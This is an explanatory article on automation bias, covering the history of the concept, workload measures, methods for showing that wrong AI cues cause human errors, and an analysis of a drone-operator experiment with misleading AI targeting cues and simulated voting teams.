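# Automation bias in human-AI teams: how misleading AI cues and high workload lead operators into error

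## What is automation bias, and what counts as high workload?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence and weighing it oneself. A wrong recommendation then usually leads to a wrong decision. Psychologists working with NASA were using the term by the mid-1990s in studies of how pilots use cockpit computers. Researchers now also study the bias in other settings where people make decisions with a machine's help, including hospitals, power plants and military surveillance.

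A laboratory experiment in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025) shows how automation bias can happen. Volunteers wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the view from a drone flying 25 metres above the ground. In each trial, an object came into view in simulated night-time light, and a reticle, the marker that frames an object in a targeting display, appeared over it. The reticle was red if the AI had classified the object as a target and blue if it had not. The operator had two and a half seconds to press one of two buttons. After two seconds the reticle turned white as a warning, and half a second later it disappeared. Any later answer counted as a miss. The researchers had told the operators that the AI was not perfect and that the final judgement was theirs.

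Now suppose the object is a target and the reticle is blue. The blue reticle is a misleading cue, meaning an AI output that is wrong on that trial, either because the experimenters arranged it or because the system failed. The operator can still see the object, though in poor light. An operator who presses the non-target button because the reticle is blue has made a commission error, which means acting on a wrong recommendation although evidence against it was available. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a warning light stays dark and the pilot never notices the failing engine. The blue reticle case is better described as a commission error because the operator acted on an explicit AI recommendation, although it resembles an omission error in that the operator missed a threat.

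### Where the idea came from

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, studied this problem for much of the 1990s. The aviation industry had promoted automation because human error caused many accidents. In *Automation*, her final report to NASA, Skitka argued that automated aids might create new kinds of human error rather than eliminate it. Her definitions of omission and commission errors are essentially the ones above. Her definition of commission error covers two different lapses: following the aid without checking it, and following it despite contrary evidence in plain view.

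The researchers were cautious about the idea at first. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) used the term "automation bias" in its subtitle in January 1996, but that August *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) still referred only to a "possible" bias. In a later study of airline-style cockpits with electronic displays, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues called the bias "recently documented" and applied the term to errors that come from using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut.

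That wording ties the bias to errors, which is slightly awkward because an operator who copies a correct blue reticle without glancing at the object has taken the same shortcut as one who copies a wrong one. When the reticle is correct, nobody can detect the shortcut from the button press. It seems cleaner to treat the shortcut as the bias and the error as evidence for it, and the term is best read that way below.

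Skitka compared students who had an automated monitoring aid with students who had none. On six events that the aid failed to flag, the aided students missed 2.44 on average and the others missed 0.18. This difference addresses an obvious doubt about the early work, which was that people watching instruments might miss just as much without an aid.

### Complacency, trust and reliance

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than the task requires, usually while busy with something else. It describes how people divide their attention over minutes or hours, whereas automation bias describes how they reach a particular decision. The two overlap most in omission errors. For example, a pilot who misses a fault that the automation didn't flag has often also stopped watching the gauges.

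Researchers disagree about whether automation bias and complacency overlap enough to drop the distinction. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) report that some researchers stress the different causes of the two, while others see the same mechanisms of attention and decision underneath both. They use the terms interchangeably for simplicity, but this causes a problem for questions about workload. In the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey locate complacency in conditions of multiple-task load, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. If complacency by its nature occurs in busy people, finding it among them is no surprise. A study of complacency does not settle whether busy people also accept more wrong recommendations.

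Romeo and Conti take their definition of trust from a 2004 paper by Lee and See, who describe it as the attitude that an automated agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, the degree to which someone's decisions move toward the aid's advice, whether that advice is right or wrong. Trust and reliance often go together, but not always. An operator who thinks poorly of the AI may still follow it in the dark because they have nothing better to go on, and one who thinks highly of it may overrule it on an object that is plain to see. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a weak substitute for a record of what people did.

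Reliance also differs from automation bias. Suppose an aid gives advice on 100 trials and is right on 90 of them. With plenty of time, an operator follows 63 of the 90 correct recommendations and 7 of the 10 wrong ones. Under time pressure, the same operator follows 73 of the correct ones and still 7 of the wrong ones. Reliance has risen from 70 trials to 80, but the operator accepts no more wrong recommendations than before. A researcher who reported only the total would correctly show that the operator relies on the aid more under pressure, but could wrongly conclude that pressure also makes the operator more prone to the aid's errors.

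Operators can also make the opposite error. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, meaning over-reliance, from disuse, meaning neglect of an aid that would have helped. More recent work on AI often calls this kind of reluctance algorithm aversion. In the drone task, disuse would mean distrusting a correct red reticle over a dim shape and pressing the non-target button. Disuse matters when judging any remedy for over-reliance, because the easiest way to stop people following bad advice is to make them suspicious of all advice, and most advice from a decent system is good.

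### What "high workload" can mean

Workload is the demand a task places on a person's limited attention and memory. Experimenters raise it in at least three ways: by giving people less time, giving them more tasks at once, or making the evidence harder to perceive. Researchers may call any of these "high workload", but there are good reasons to expect their effects to differ.

A shorter time limit gives the operator less chance to use the evidence, without making the evidence itself any worse. The operator may have to answer before verification (checking the advice against evidence that does not come from the aid). This seems likely to increase automation bias, but a tight enough limit might instead make people rely on their own first impression, because advice also takes time to read and absorb, especially when it comes as text or arrives late.

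Extra tasks compete for the operator's visual attention and memory, even if the evidence and the deadline stay the same. Routine monitoring probably suffers first. A pilot who is busy on the radio may never look at the gauge that contradicts the aid. Complacency and omission errors tend to arise in these conditions. This kind of workload is less obviously relevant to a task like the drone trial, where the operator looks at one object at a time and has nothing else to do.

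Poorer evidence is a separate difficulty, because in darkness or fog an operator who uses all the time allowed still learns less. If the aid stays accurate in those conditions while the operator becomes less accurate, some of the operator's added reliance on the aid is justified. More frequent agreement with the cue therefore doesn't show by itself that operators have stopped thinking.

In the experiment described at the start, "high workload" was of this last kind. Baker and colleagues imitated night by halving the virtual light level and lowering the sun by nine degrees, but kept the same two-and-a-half-second limit as by day. Any difference between the two conditions therefore reflects the lighting, and the experiment did not test whether tighter deadlines or multitasking would have the same effect. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, a follow-up by Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026),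 kept the poor light throughout and varied the AI's speed and accuracy.

A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Romeo and Conti, found automation bias in single tasks as well as in multitasking, and tied it more closely to cognitive load than to the number of tasks. On their account, the most important factor is how hard it is to verify that the automation is working correctly. Any of the three manipulations could make checking harder, but so could complicated advice on its own.

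### Measuring workload

Researchers usually measure how demanding a task felt by asking the people who did it, most often with a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published it in 1988 after collecting ratings of ten workload-related factors across 16 experiments, ranging from simple laboratory tasks to aircraft simulation. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) still calls the NASA-TLX the de facto method.

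People rate a task on six scales. Mental demand, physical demand and temporal demand concern what the task requires; temporal demand is the scale on which time pressure should show up. Effort, frustration and performance concern how the person responded and how well they think they did. In the original procedure each person also goes through every possible pair of scales, 15 in all, and picks the one that matters more to their own idea of workload. The number of times a person picks a scale becomes its weight, and the overall score is the weighted average:

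overall workload = (sum of weight × rating over the six scales) ÷ 15

Many researchers skip the weights and average or add the six ratings. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, looked at 29 studies that compared this "raw" version with the original. The raw version was more sensitive in some studies, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, so Hart suggested that researchers can use either one.

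The index has limits that matter for automation bias. Hart and Staveland's *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* defines workload as the cost a person incurs to reach a particular level of performance. It separates the workload a situation imposes from the workload a person experiences. Two people can experience the same situation differently, and the same score can have different sources. In Hart and Staveland's example, one task is demanding because of time pressure and another because of stressful conditions. Their ratings look comparable but stand for "two different underlying phenomena". In a hypothetical case, an operator straining to see in the dark rates mental demand 80 and temporal demand 40, while an operator racing a deadline rates them 40 and 80. If their other ratings match, their raw scores are identical. A researcher has to look at the separate scales to tell which kind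 of pressure was present, and Hart counts the scales' diagnostic value among the continuing strengths of the index.

Hart also points out that the ratings may not track performance. People can do well on a hard task while under great strain, and dull monitoring with little to do can feel very demanding. There is also no agreed "redline", a score above which workload is too high, so "high workload" in an experiment nearly always means higher than in that experiment's other condition. Comparing results across studies is therefore risky, because one laboratory may call a workload high that another would call low.

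### Where the concept stands now

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) synthesizes research for policymakers and draws on more than 100 experts. It treats automation bias as a risk to human autonomy and defines it as over-relying on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. This is a little narrower than Skitka's account, since an operator who never examined the object has not discounted any information about it. The report concludes that the bias persists with new AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and that evidence for it in work with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. It adds that the bias's size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. It does not list workload separately, though workload could count as part of the task.

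Romeo and Conti's more detailed review covers 35 peer-reviewed experimental studies from January 2015 to April 2025, with 19,774 participants in total. They excluded preprints and conference proceedings, which leaves a gap because computer scientists publish much of their work on human–AI decisions there. Romeo and Conti accept the older explanations, too much trust and too little attention, and add other influences: knowledge of AI, professional expertise, cognitive style, how trust develops over time, the complexity of the AI's explanations, and how much work it takes to verify the advice.

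Romeo and Conti, however, cite two earlier reviews, one by Lyell and Coiera and one by Goddard and colleagues from 2012, when they introduce time pressure and cognitive overload as causes. Both reviews concerned traditional computer-based aids. The claim that pressure makes automation bias more likely was therefore already part of the standard account before most of the experiments on AI advice, and it needs to be checked against them.

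## How can an experiment show that the cue caused the error?

An operator who sees a wrong cue and gives a wrong answer may have followed the cue. The operator may also have misjudged the object without help and merely happened to agree with it. The button press is the same either way. In a task with only two possible answers, every error on a wrong-cue trial is also an agreement with the cue:

accuracy on wrong-cue trials = 1 − rate of agreement with the cue

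If operators were right on 45% of wrong-cue trials, reporting that they followed the wrong cue on the other 55% repeats the same fact. Neither figure measures how many errors the cue caused.

Suppose a group of people classify 100 dimly lit objects without any cue and get 70 right. A comparable group sees the same objects, each with a wrong cue, and gets 45 right. The second group made 55 errors, but the first made 30 without a cue, so the wrong cues account for a net increase of 25. They might have misled people on 28 objects and, on three others, seemed odd enough that people looked more closely and got right what they would otherwise have got wrong.

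To attribute an error to the cue, then, a researcher needs an estimate of what the person would have answered without it.

### The same events with and without an aid

The most direct way to get that estimate is to give some people an aid and others none, then compare their performance on identical events. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick did this in a 1999 simulated-flight study, whose main result appears in the previous section.

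Eighty undergraduates flew eight simulated flights of 8 minutes 20 seconds each on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep their aircraft's symbol on a moving target. This task demanded the most constant attention. They also watched a map and pressed one of two buttons whenever the aircraft passed a red or blue waypoint. They watched four gauges as well, and pressed a button if one entered its red zone, or a reset button if three entered theirs together. The eight flights contained 100 map and gauge events in total.

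Half the students also had an automated monitoring aid, which announced events in a corner of the screen and gave instructions for responding to them. The researchers warned them that the aid could miss events or give faulty instructions, and that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six events, and for six others it gave an instruction that conflicted with the instruments.

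The aided students missed 41% of the silent events, compared with 3% for the unaided students, according to Aviation Today's summary of the published article. In Skitka's report to NASA, the aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%. Nine of the 39 students in that analysis followed all six, and only one followed none.

The two groups' omission errors can be compared directly because neither group received a prompt. Skitka gave no unaided rate for commission errors, reasoning that they are logically possible only with an aid. Only an aided student can obey a wrong instruction, but an unaided student could still press the wrong button at the same moment, and the aided group's commission errors should be compared with that rate. Skitka's averages allow a rough estimate. Unaided students got 83.68 of the 100 events right, including 71.85 of the 88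 on which the other group's aid worked properly, which leaves 11.83 of the remaining 12. They noticed 5.82 of the six silent events, so they must have made almost no errors on the six events where the aid misled the other group. If Skitka scored all these events the same way in the totals, the aid caused nearly all of the 3.92 commission errors.

The same figures show why the events have to match. Unaided students were right on about 82% of the 88 ordinary events and nearly 99% of the 12 critical ones, so a researcher who used 82% as the baseline would have underestimated the damage the aid did. The scoring may explain some of the difference between the two rates, because any response to a silent event, even a wrong one, counted as noticing it.

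Students with the aid also got more events right, averaging 88.67 out of 100, about five more than students without it. The study is good evidence that an imperfect aid can cause particular errors while reducing errors overall. It provides no evidence about workload, because both groups did the same joystick task at the same pace and rated the experiment equally difficult.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports the same kind of comparison for wrong advice, and it does include the unaided error rate. In the study, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Fourteen had to diagnose every fault themselves, and 42 had one of three versions of a diagnostic aid. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students accepted it. Of the 14 students without an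 aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. The error rate was 43% with the wrong advice and 7% without an aid, so the difficulty of the fault alone cannot explain the aided rate.

Another option, which needs fewer people, is to have each person judge some cases with the aid and some without. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians judged three cases without AI and then six with it. The unaided cases always came first, so practice or tiredness could affect the comparison. The researchers also drew the unaided cases from all 45 in their set, but chose three of the six aided ones because the model had made a potentially harmful error on them. Those three may be hard for clinicians too, so a fair baseline needs unaided judgements of the same cases.

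### Asking for a first judgement

Most recent experiments record what each person thinks before the advice arrives. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI when they should. Twenty of the studies asked for a first judgement, gave the advice, and then asked for a final judgement. This design lets researchers identify the individual decisions that changed. When a correct first judgement becomes wrong after wrong advice, the change is called a negative consultation.

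*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that the method gives no information about reliance when a person's first judgement already agrees with the advice. The person may have deferred to the AI or kept their own view. In a two-choice task, anyone who starts out wrong on a trial with wrong advice already agrees with it, so the method can show that the advice misled someone only if they started out right.

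People also change their minds without any advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials in an identification task. The control group gave only a first answer, so the study has no rate of spontaneous switching to subtract from the 9%. A better control group would answer twice with no advice in between. The problem probably grows with the delay between the two judgements. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) left two weeks between pathologists' unaided and aided readings of the same images. The delay made the pathologists less likely to remember their first answers, but it also allowed more time for changes unrelated to the AI.

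More fundamentally, asking for a first judgement changes the task. Someone who has just committed to an answer has already looked at the evidence, which is the step people skip when they show automation bias. The drone operators in the previous section were not asked for a first judgement, so experiments that ask for one probably understate the bias in settings like theirs.

The alternative is to show the advice together with the evidence. This is closer to how many people use AI, but it gives no baseline unless the researchers add a condition without advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, always with an AI's opinion on the screen. People who saw only the AI's overall verdict overrode it on 43.8% of the trials where it was wrong. People who also saw separate verdicts based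 on the photographs and the specifications, with explanations, did so on 35.4%. Mishra and colleagues assigned people to displays at random, which makes the comparison fair, but they cannot tell how many of the errors the AI caused under either display because nobody judged the cars without it.

### Measures of how far people follow advice

Researchers can turn first judgements, advice and final judgements into a number in several ways, and the choice of method greatly affects the result. The table below describes 200 invented decisions in a two-choice task with an AI that is right 80% of the time.

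| First answer | Advice | Decisions | Changed after the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 112 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 48 | 30, to the right answer |
| Right | Wrong | 28 | 10, to the wrong answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | 12 | 0 |

The negative-consultation rate, as Rosbach and colleagues calculate it, is

(right first answers changed to wrong after wrong advice) ÷ (all aided decisions) = 10 ÷ 200 = 5%

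This rate depends heavily on how often the AI errs. If the AI made half as many mistakes and people treated each mistake the same way, the rate would halve. Dividing instead by the decisions in which the person could have been misled gives 10 ÷ 28, or 36%. Raees and Papangelis list a measure of over-reliance that divides by all the cases where the first answer and the advice differ, which gives 10 ÷ 76, or 13%. Negative-consultation rates from different studies may not be directly comparable, because the studies may use different denominators.

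Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, which Max Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoid this problem by treating good and bad advice separately:

relative AI reliance = (wrong first answers corrected after right advice) ÷ (wrong first answers that met right advice) = 30 ÷ 48 = 0.63

relative self-reliance = (right first answers kept despite wrong advice) ÷ (right first answers that met wrong advice) = 18 ÷ 28 = 0.64

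Someone who always obeys the AI scores 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. Neither score is informative on its own, because a high self-reliance score may only mean that the person always ignores the AI.

The change in accuracy on misleading trials compares the share of right answers before and after wrong advice. In the example people start with 28 of 40 right and finish with 18 of 40:

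change in accuracy = 0.45 − 0.70 = −0.25

These are the same proportions as at the start of this section, and the change is again 25 errors per hundred. But accuracy over all 200 decisions rises from 70% to 80%, so the harm would not show in a report of overall accuracy alone.

When the answer is a quantity, researchers often use the weight of advice, where I is the first estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate:

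weight of advice = (F − I) ÷ (A − I)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 30% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, the AI says 10% and the pathologist settles on 20%. The weight of advice is (20 − 30) ÷ (10 − 30) = 0.5. A move from 80% to 70% after advice of 60% has the same weight. Rosbach and colleagues count an estimate as correct if it is on the same side of 25%, the threshold for a type of DNA test, as the true value. If the true values are 40% and 80%, only the first move leads to an error, because it crosses the threshold.

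Weight of advice therefore measures only reliance. It is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and it falls below 0 if people move away from the advice or rises above 1 if they overshoot it. Researchers often reset these values to 0 or 1, which can hide the true size of the effect, as Rosbach and colleagues note.

### Existing data with the baseline put back

Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, proposes a "Resilience Stress Test" that uses only the trials with wrong advice. Each person's result consists of their accuracy before the advice, their accuracy after it and the difference. Liu applied the test to data from earlier experiments.

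In one experiment, 244 people without special expertise made 24 judgements about art, five of them with misleading AI advice. On those five, they were right 51.2% of the time before seeing the advice and 34.0% after, a drop of 17.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 14.3 to 20.2). In another, 223 dermatology professionals made 24 judgements in their own field, again with five misleading trials, and their accuracy on those trials fell from 51.0% to 43.9%, a drop of 7.1 points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 9.0). Both intervals are well above zero, but the drops are much smaller than the final error rates. In the art task, about 66% of final answers were wrong, but 49% had been wrong before anyone saw the AI's advice.

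Liu's reanalysis of a trip-planning experiment with 258 people is the most instructive for the question of workload. Final accuracy on misleading trials ranged from 20.9% to 72.1% across six versions of the task, and it varied strongly with the task's complexity. However, the versions differed mostly in how hard people found them before they saw the advice. Average accuracy was 47.3% before the advice and 45.7% after it, and once Liu adjusted for the first judgements, the evidence for an effect of complexity was weak (p = .119). If an experiment on workload recorded only final answers, it could easily seem that workload made people more vulnerable to bad advice when it had only made the task harder.

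Liu developed the method while inspecting these datasets, so the reanalysis is not an independent test of it. The before-and-after difference also includes any changes of mind that would have happened without advice. The smaller drop among dermatologists does not show that professionals resist bad advice better, because the two experiments used different tasks.

In the art data, participants who lost less accuracy on the five misleading trials tended to do worse on the 19 trials where the AI was right, with a correlation of −0.61. Many of them seem to have been ignoring the AI in general, so resistance to bad advice is not necessarily a success.

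### Watching what people check, and changing the aid midway

Once a comparison group has established that the aid caused an error, a record of what people looked at can help explain it. In the life-support simulation, each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, then remained visible for ten seconds. Manzey and colleagues could therefore see which students had opened the readings they needed to verify the aid's diagnosis. Of the 18 who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened all of these readings and seven had not, so not everyone who followed the bad advice had failed to check it. But a click shows only that a reading was on the screen, so we can't tell from the log whether the 11 understood what they saw.

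Researchers can also make the aid suddenly worse and watch how people adapt. Liu reanalysed a chess experiment in which 100 participants each completed 30 trials and the AI's accuracy changed after trial 20. In the group whose AI dropped from 80% to 20% accuracy, people chose the better move 69.6% of the time in the ten trials before the change, 20.8% in the next five trials and 32.8% in the last five. Liu divides each of the two later figures by the first, which gives 0.30 and 0.47, and uses their average, 0.385, to measure how much of their performance people retained.

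People's first judgements, made before they saw the AI's suggestion, did not worsen as sharply, so the problem arose when they used the advice. But the drop from 69.6% combines the loss of good advice that corrected people's mistakes with the effect of bad advice that misled them. Only the second is automation bias, and to isolate it a researcher has to compare final answers with unaided ones on the same positions. Unlike a single before-and-after comparison, this design can show how quickly people recover.

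### Why there are so few critical trials

All these designs depend on trials where the aid is wrong, and a realistic aid is rarely wrong. If the aid is right 98% of the time, a participant must complete about 250 trials to encounter five errors. Researchers can make the aid err more often, but participants then learn to distrust it, and the experiment no longer tests how people work with a good system. In the 1999 flight study, the aid gave correct instructions 94% of the time, but students estimated its accuracy at about 82%. In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that a failure affected people more strongly than a run of reliable performance did, so a participant's second wrong cue is not equivalent to their first.

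One solution is to give each person a single failure after a long reliable run, as in the life-support study, but this yields only one critical observation per person. The three versions of the aid in that study misled five, six and seven students out of 14, and with groups this small a statistical test could detect only a very large difference. Most of the other experiments above get more observations per person by making the aid fail more often. The aid was wrong on five of 24 trials in the art and dermatology studies and on four of 16 in the used-car study, so it was right only 75% to 80% of the time.

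Because wrong-cue trials are scarce, an experiment may detect a rise in reliance but miss an equally large rise in accepted errors. Researchers can measure reliance on every trial, but they can measure errors of automation bias only on the few trials where the aid fails. The used-car study shows a similar pattern. Between the plainest display and the fullest one, agreement with right advice rose by 9.6 percentage points and agreement with wrong advice by 8.4. Mishra and colleagues found a clear difference among the four displays in the 2,880 trials with right advice (p = .0008), but no significant difference in the 960 with wrong advice (p = .218). Anyone who read only the p-values would conclude that people had followed more good advice and no more bad advice. When a study of time pressure reports that pattern, its interpretation depends on how many wrong-cue trials the researchers had and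 how large an increase they could have missed.

### The design that would test the workload claim

An experiment that tests whether workload makes people more vulnerable to wrong cues needs six conditions: a right cue, a wrong cue and no cue, each under low and high workload. The invented results below show why the no-cue condition matters.

| Right answers per 100 | Low workload | High workload, outcome A | High workload, outcome B |
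|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| Wrong cue | 75 | 55 | 45 |
| Errors due to the cue | 15 | 15 | 25 |

In outcome A, errors on wrong-cue trials rise from 25 to 45 under high workload, which looks alarming. But people without a cue also make 20 more errors, and the cue does no more damage than before. Only outcome B supports the claim that workload increases automation bias. The quantity to test is a difference between differences:

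extra harm from the cue = (no cue − wrong cue, under high workload) − (no cue − wrong cue, under low workload)

This is 0 in outcome A and 10 in outcome B. The trials with correct cues show whether people under high workload also follow more correct advice, as they would if they were simply relying on the aid more.

Whether outcome B shows extra harm depends on whether the researcher compares percentages or odds. The wrong cue cuts the odds of a right answer by about two-thirds under both levels of workload, so the extra harm appears only in the percentages. To people affected by the errors, the ten additional mistakes per hundred probably matter more than the odds, but researchers should choose the scale before they see the data.

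The experimenters should also choose which items the AI gets wrong. A working AI tends to fail on particular items, which may be the hard ones. If the researchers plant the errors, they can rotate the cues so that one participant sees an item with a right cue, another sees it with a wrong cue and a third sees it with none. The item's difficulty then cancels out when the conditions are compared. Rosbach and colleagues crossed the presence of AI advice with time pressure, which gave them a no-advice condition, but they used a working model and so could not rotate its errors.

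To detect an effect of the same size, the full design needs twice as many trials per condition as a test of a single cue effect. This is because, with equal numbers of trials in each condition, the difference between differences has a standard error about 1.4 times as large. Many of those trials have to be wrong-cue trials, which are the scarcest.

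## What happened when drone operators were given misleading AI cues?

The drone experiment that Baker and colleagues published in late 2025 covers two of the six conditions needed to test the workload claim: right and wrong cues, both in poor light. Simulated teams of eight operators chose correctly 99.0% of the time when the cue was right and 42.6% of the time when it was wrong. It is much less clear how much workload contributed to that drop.

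Christopher Baker works at Queen's University Belfast and Stephen Hinton at Liverpool John Moores University, and the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funded their research. They mainly aimed to find out whether EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp, could protect a team from an AI's mistakes. The researchers created automation bias to test a remedy for it, which probably explains why some comparisons that matter for workload are missing.

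### Seventeen operators and about 24 wrong cues each

The researchers recruited 20 people and analysed data from 17, excluding three because of poor EEG data or technical problems. Each operator completed six eight-minute blocks, three in simulated daylight and three in low light. Each block contained 30 non-targets and 20 targets, which stood at different angles and distances to the side of the drone's path, so some were presumably easier to recognise than others. After each button press, the operator tilted a joystick to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. A cap with 32 electrodes recorded EEG throughout.

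Baker and colleagues do not state how often the reticle was the wrong colour, but their results for two-person teams allow an estimate. If two people vote and a coin settles their disagreements, the pair will on average be right exactly as often as its members are individually. This holds whether or not the two tend to make the same mistakes. The simulated pairs were right on 84.53% of all trials, 91.72% of trials with a right cue and 46.53% of trials with a wrong one. If s is the share of wrong cues, then

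91.72 × (1 − s) + 46.53 × s = 84.53

and s is about 0.16. That makes roughly 24 misleading trials per operator out of 150 in low light, or about 400 button presses for the whole group.

Individual operators were right on 43.5% of the misleading trials. The figure for pairs should be the same, but it is three points higher, possibly because the researchers removed some trials, including those with very late responses, before simulating the teams.

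Neither experiment with AI cues had a no-cue condition to compare this figure with. The closest substitute is a third experiment by the same group, reported in *Decoding Decision Correctness from EEG Under High Cognitive Workload in Virtual Reality* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026). In it, 23 people did the same kind of drone task, and the paper's description of the reticle mentions no AI verdict. Participants were right 93.84% of the time in daylight and 77.55% in low light, and their average response time rose from 0.81 to 1.40 seconds.

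If 77.55% is a fair baseline, the wrong cue lowered operators' accuracy in low light by about 34 percentage points and the right cue raised it by about 14. Dim light alone would then explain well under half of the errors on misleading trials. The baseline could be too high for those trials, because people were less accurate on targets than on non-targets (81% against 90% correct across both lighting conditions) and the AI may have mislabelled mostly targets. That would reduce the estimated effect of the wrong cue, but it seems unlikely to account for all 34 points.

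In the same comparison, the AI helped overall. Across right and wrong cues together, operators who had it were correct on about 84.5% of low-light trials, seven percentage points more than those without it. The AI alone was right about as often, so the operators' own eyesight added almost nothing to the average result. They corrected some of the AI's errors but introduced about as many of their own.

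The operators' confidence ratings were a poor guide to which answers were wrong. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was r = .158, so confidence accounted for about 2.5% of the variation in whether an answer was right. A supervisor who used these ratings to choose which answers to double-check would have missed many of the errors.

### Why eight operators did no better than one

Voting is a safeguard against individual mistakes. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if voters make their errors independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. It becomes less reliable if each voter is more likely to be wrong. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) states that for a majority vote to work well, individuals must do better than chance and their errors must not be highly correlated.

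A wrong reticle undermines the first condition for everybody at once, because all the operators see the same wrong colour on the same object. Suppose eight people each have a 43.5% chance of being right on a misleading trial and decide independently, with a coin toss to settle ties. The binomial distribution gives

- five or more right: 23.2%
- exactly four right: 25.5%, of which the coin toss rescues half, or 12.8%
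- correct team decisions in total: 36.0%

So even a team of fully independent voters would have done worse than one of them alone. The simulated teams scored 42.6%, better than 36% and close to a single operator's accuracy.

This is a little surprising, since Baker and colleagues attribute the teams' failure to correlated error. Correlation reduces the benefit of voting when people are usually right, but it also reduces the harm when they are usually wrong. If all eight operators always gave the same answer, the team would be right 43.5% of the time, the same as one operator. The teams were right less than 50% of the time because the individual operators were. The teams most likely stayed above 36% because some wrong cues fooled nearly everyone and others fooled few people.

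Some of that agreement would probably exist without an AI, because people find the same items hard. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) examined existing data in which many people had judged the same items. Three people labelling the same photograph were all wrong 39 times as often as independent errors would predict. For judgements of emotion in video clips and forecasts of world events, they were all wrong 2.7 times as often. To isolate the effect of a shared cue, a researcher would need to measure how often people err together both with and without it. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of AI-assisted cancer diagnosis, uses a suitable method, comparing three-person votes in each condition with what independent voters of the same accuracy would achieve.

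The shared cue's effect is easier to see over all the trials, right cues and wrong ones together. *Odds Law* (2026) includes a theorem for voters who are independent except for some shared circumstances, S. If p(S) is each voter's chance of being right under those circumstances, then as the number of voters grows without limit

probability that the majority is wrong → probability that p(S) < ½

In the drone task, the reticle's colour is one of the circumstances the operators share. If every wrong cue pushed the average operator's accuracy below 50%, about 16% of decisions would be wrong however many operators voted. If only some wrong cues did so, the minimum error rate would be lower but still above zero.

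The eight-person teams were already close to such a floor. Their accuracy was 99.0% with correct cues and 42.6% with misleading ones, which gives about 90% overall when weighted by the estimated proportion of each, compared with 84.5% for one operator. Voting removed nearly all the errors that operators made when the cue was right, but it hardly changed the number of errors on misleading trials. Those trials accounted for a little over half of an individual's errors and more than 90% of a team's.

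The operators worked alone, and the researchers later simulated teams by combining their answers in every possible way. Seventeen people can form 24,310 different teams of eight, and across all team sizes and trials the researchers simulated more than 11.7 million decisions. But each operator belongs to nearly half of the eight-person teams, and all the results on misleading trials come from the same 400 or so button presses. A significance test that treats overlapping teams as separate observations will make the evidence look far stronger than it is.

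The number of wrong cues is a better guide to the uncertainty. If a typical team either clearly succeeds or clearly fails on each of 24 misleading trials, the standard error of its accuracy is about 10 percentage points. The gap between 42.6% and 99.0% is much too large to be chance. However, 42.6% is not reliably different from 50%, so the abstract's description of the teams as "worse than chance" may not hold in general.

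Real operators might also talk to each other before deciding, which could expose a wrong cue or spread one person's mistake. In the forecasting data from *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, pairs of forecasters who could see each other's forecasts were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. Those data don't show how real two-person crews handle bad automation.

### What the brain recordings showed

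Baker and colleagues cut the EEG recording into segments that ran from 0.2 seconds before the reticle appeared to 0.8 seconds after. They averaged many segments of the same kind, which tends to cancel out brain activity unrelated to the reticle. The result is called an event-related potential. If operators took about 1.4 seconds to respond, as people did in low light in the third experiment, most of these segments ended well before the button press.

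On failed trials, where the cue was wrong and the operator followed it, the early response at the back of the head, over the brain's visual areas, still differed between targets and non-targets. A response at the front of the head, which the researchers associate with monitoring one's own decisions, was weaker. They call the visual difference "The Truth Signal" and conclude that the operators' brains had kept the correct information about the object while the monitoring system "collapsed".

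On this account, an operator who sees a target with a blue reticle processes the target's appearance more or less normally. The error would arise later, when the operator chooses a button and follows the blue colour because the system that should detect the conflict between the colour and the target's appearance isn't working properly.

The evidence fits that account, but the comparison between targets and non-targets has a serious problem. On misleading trials, targets always have a blue reticle and non-targets always have a red one, so any difference in the brain's responses to them could be a response to colour. On failed trials, the button press differs too, because operators press the non-target button for every target and the target button for every non-target. Preparing to press a particular button is less likely to affect early activity at the back of the head, but colour could easily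 do so.

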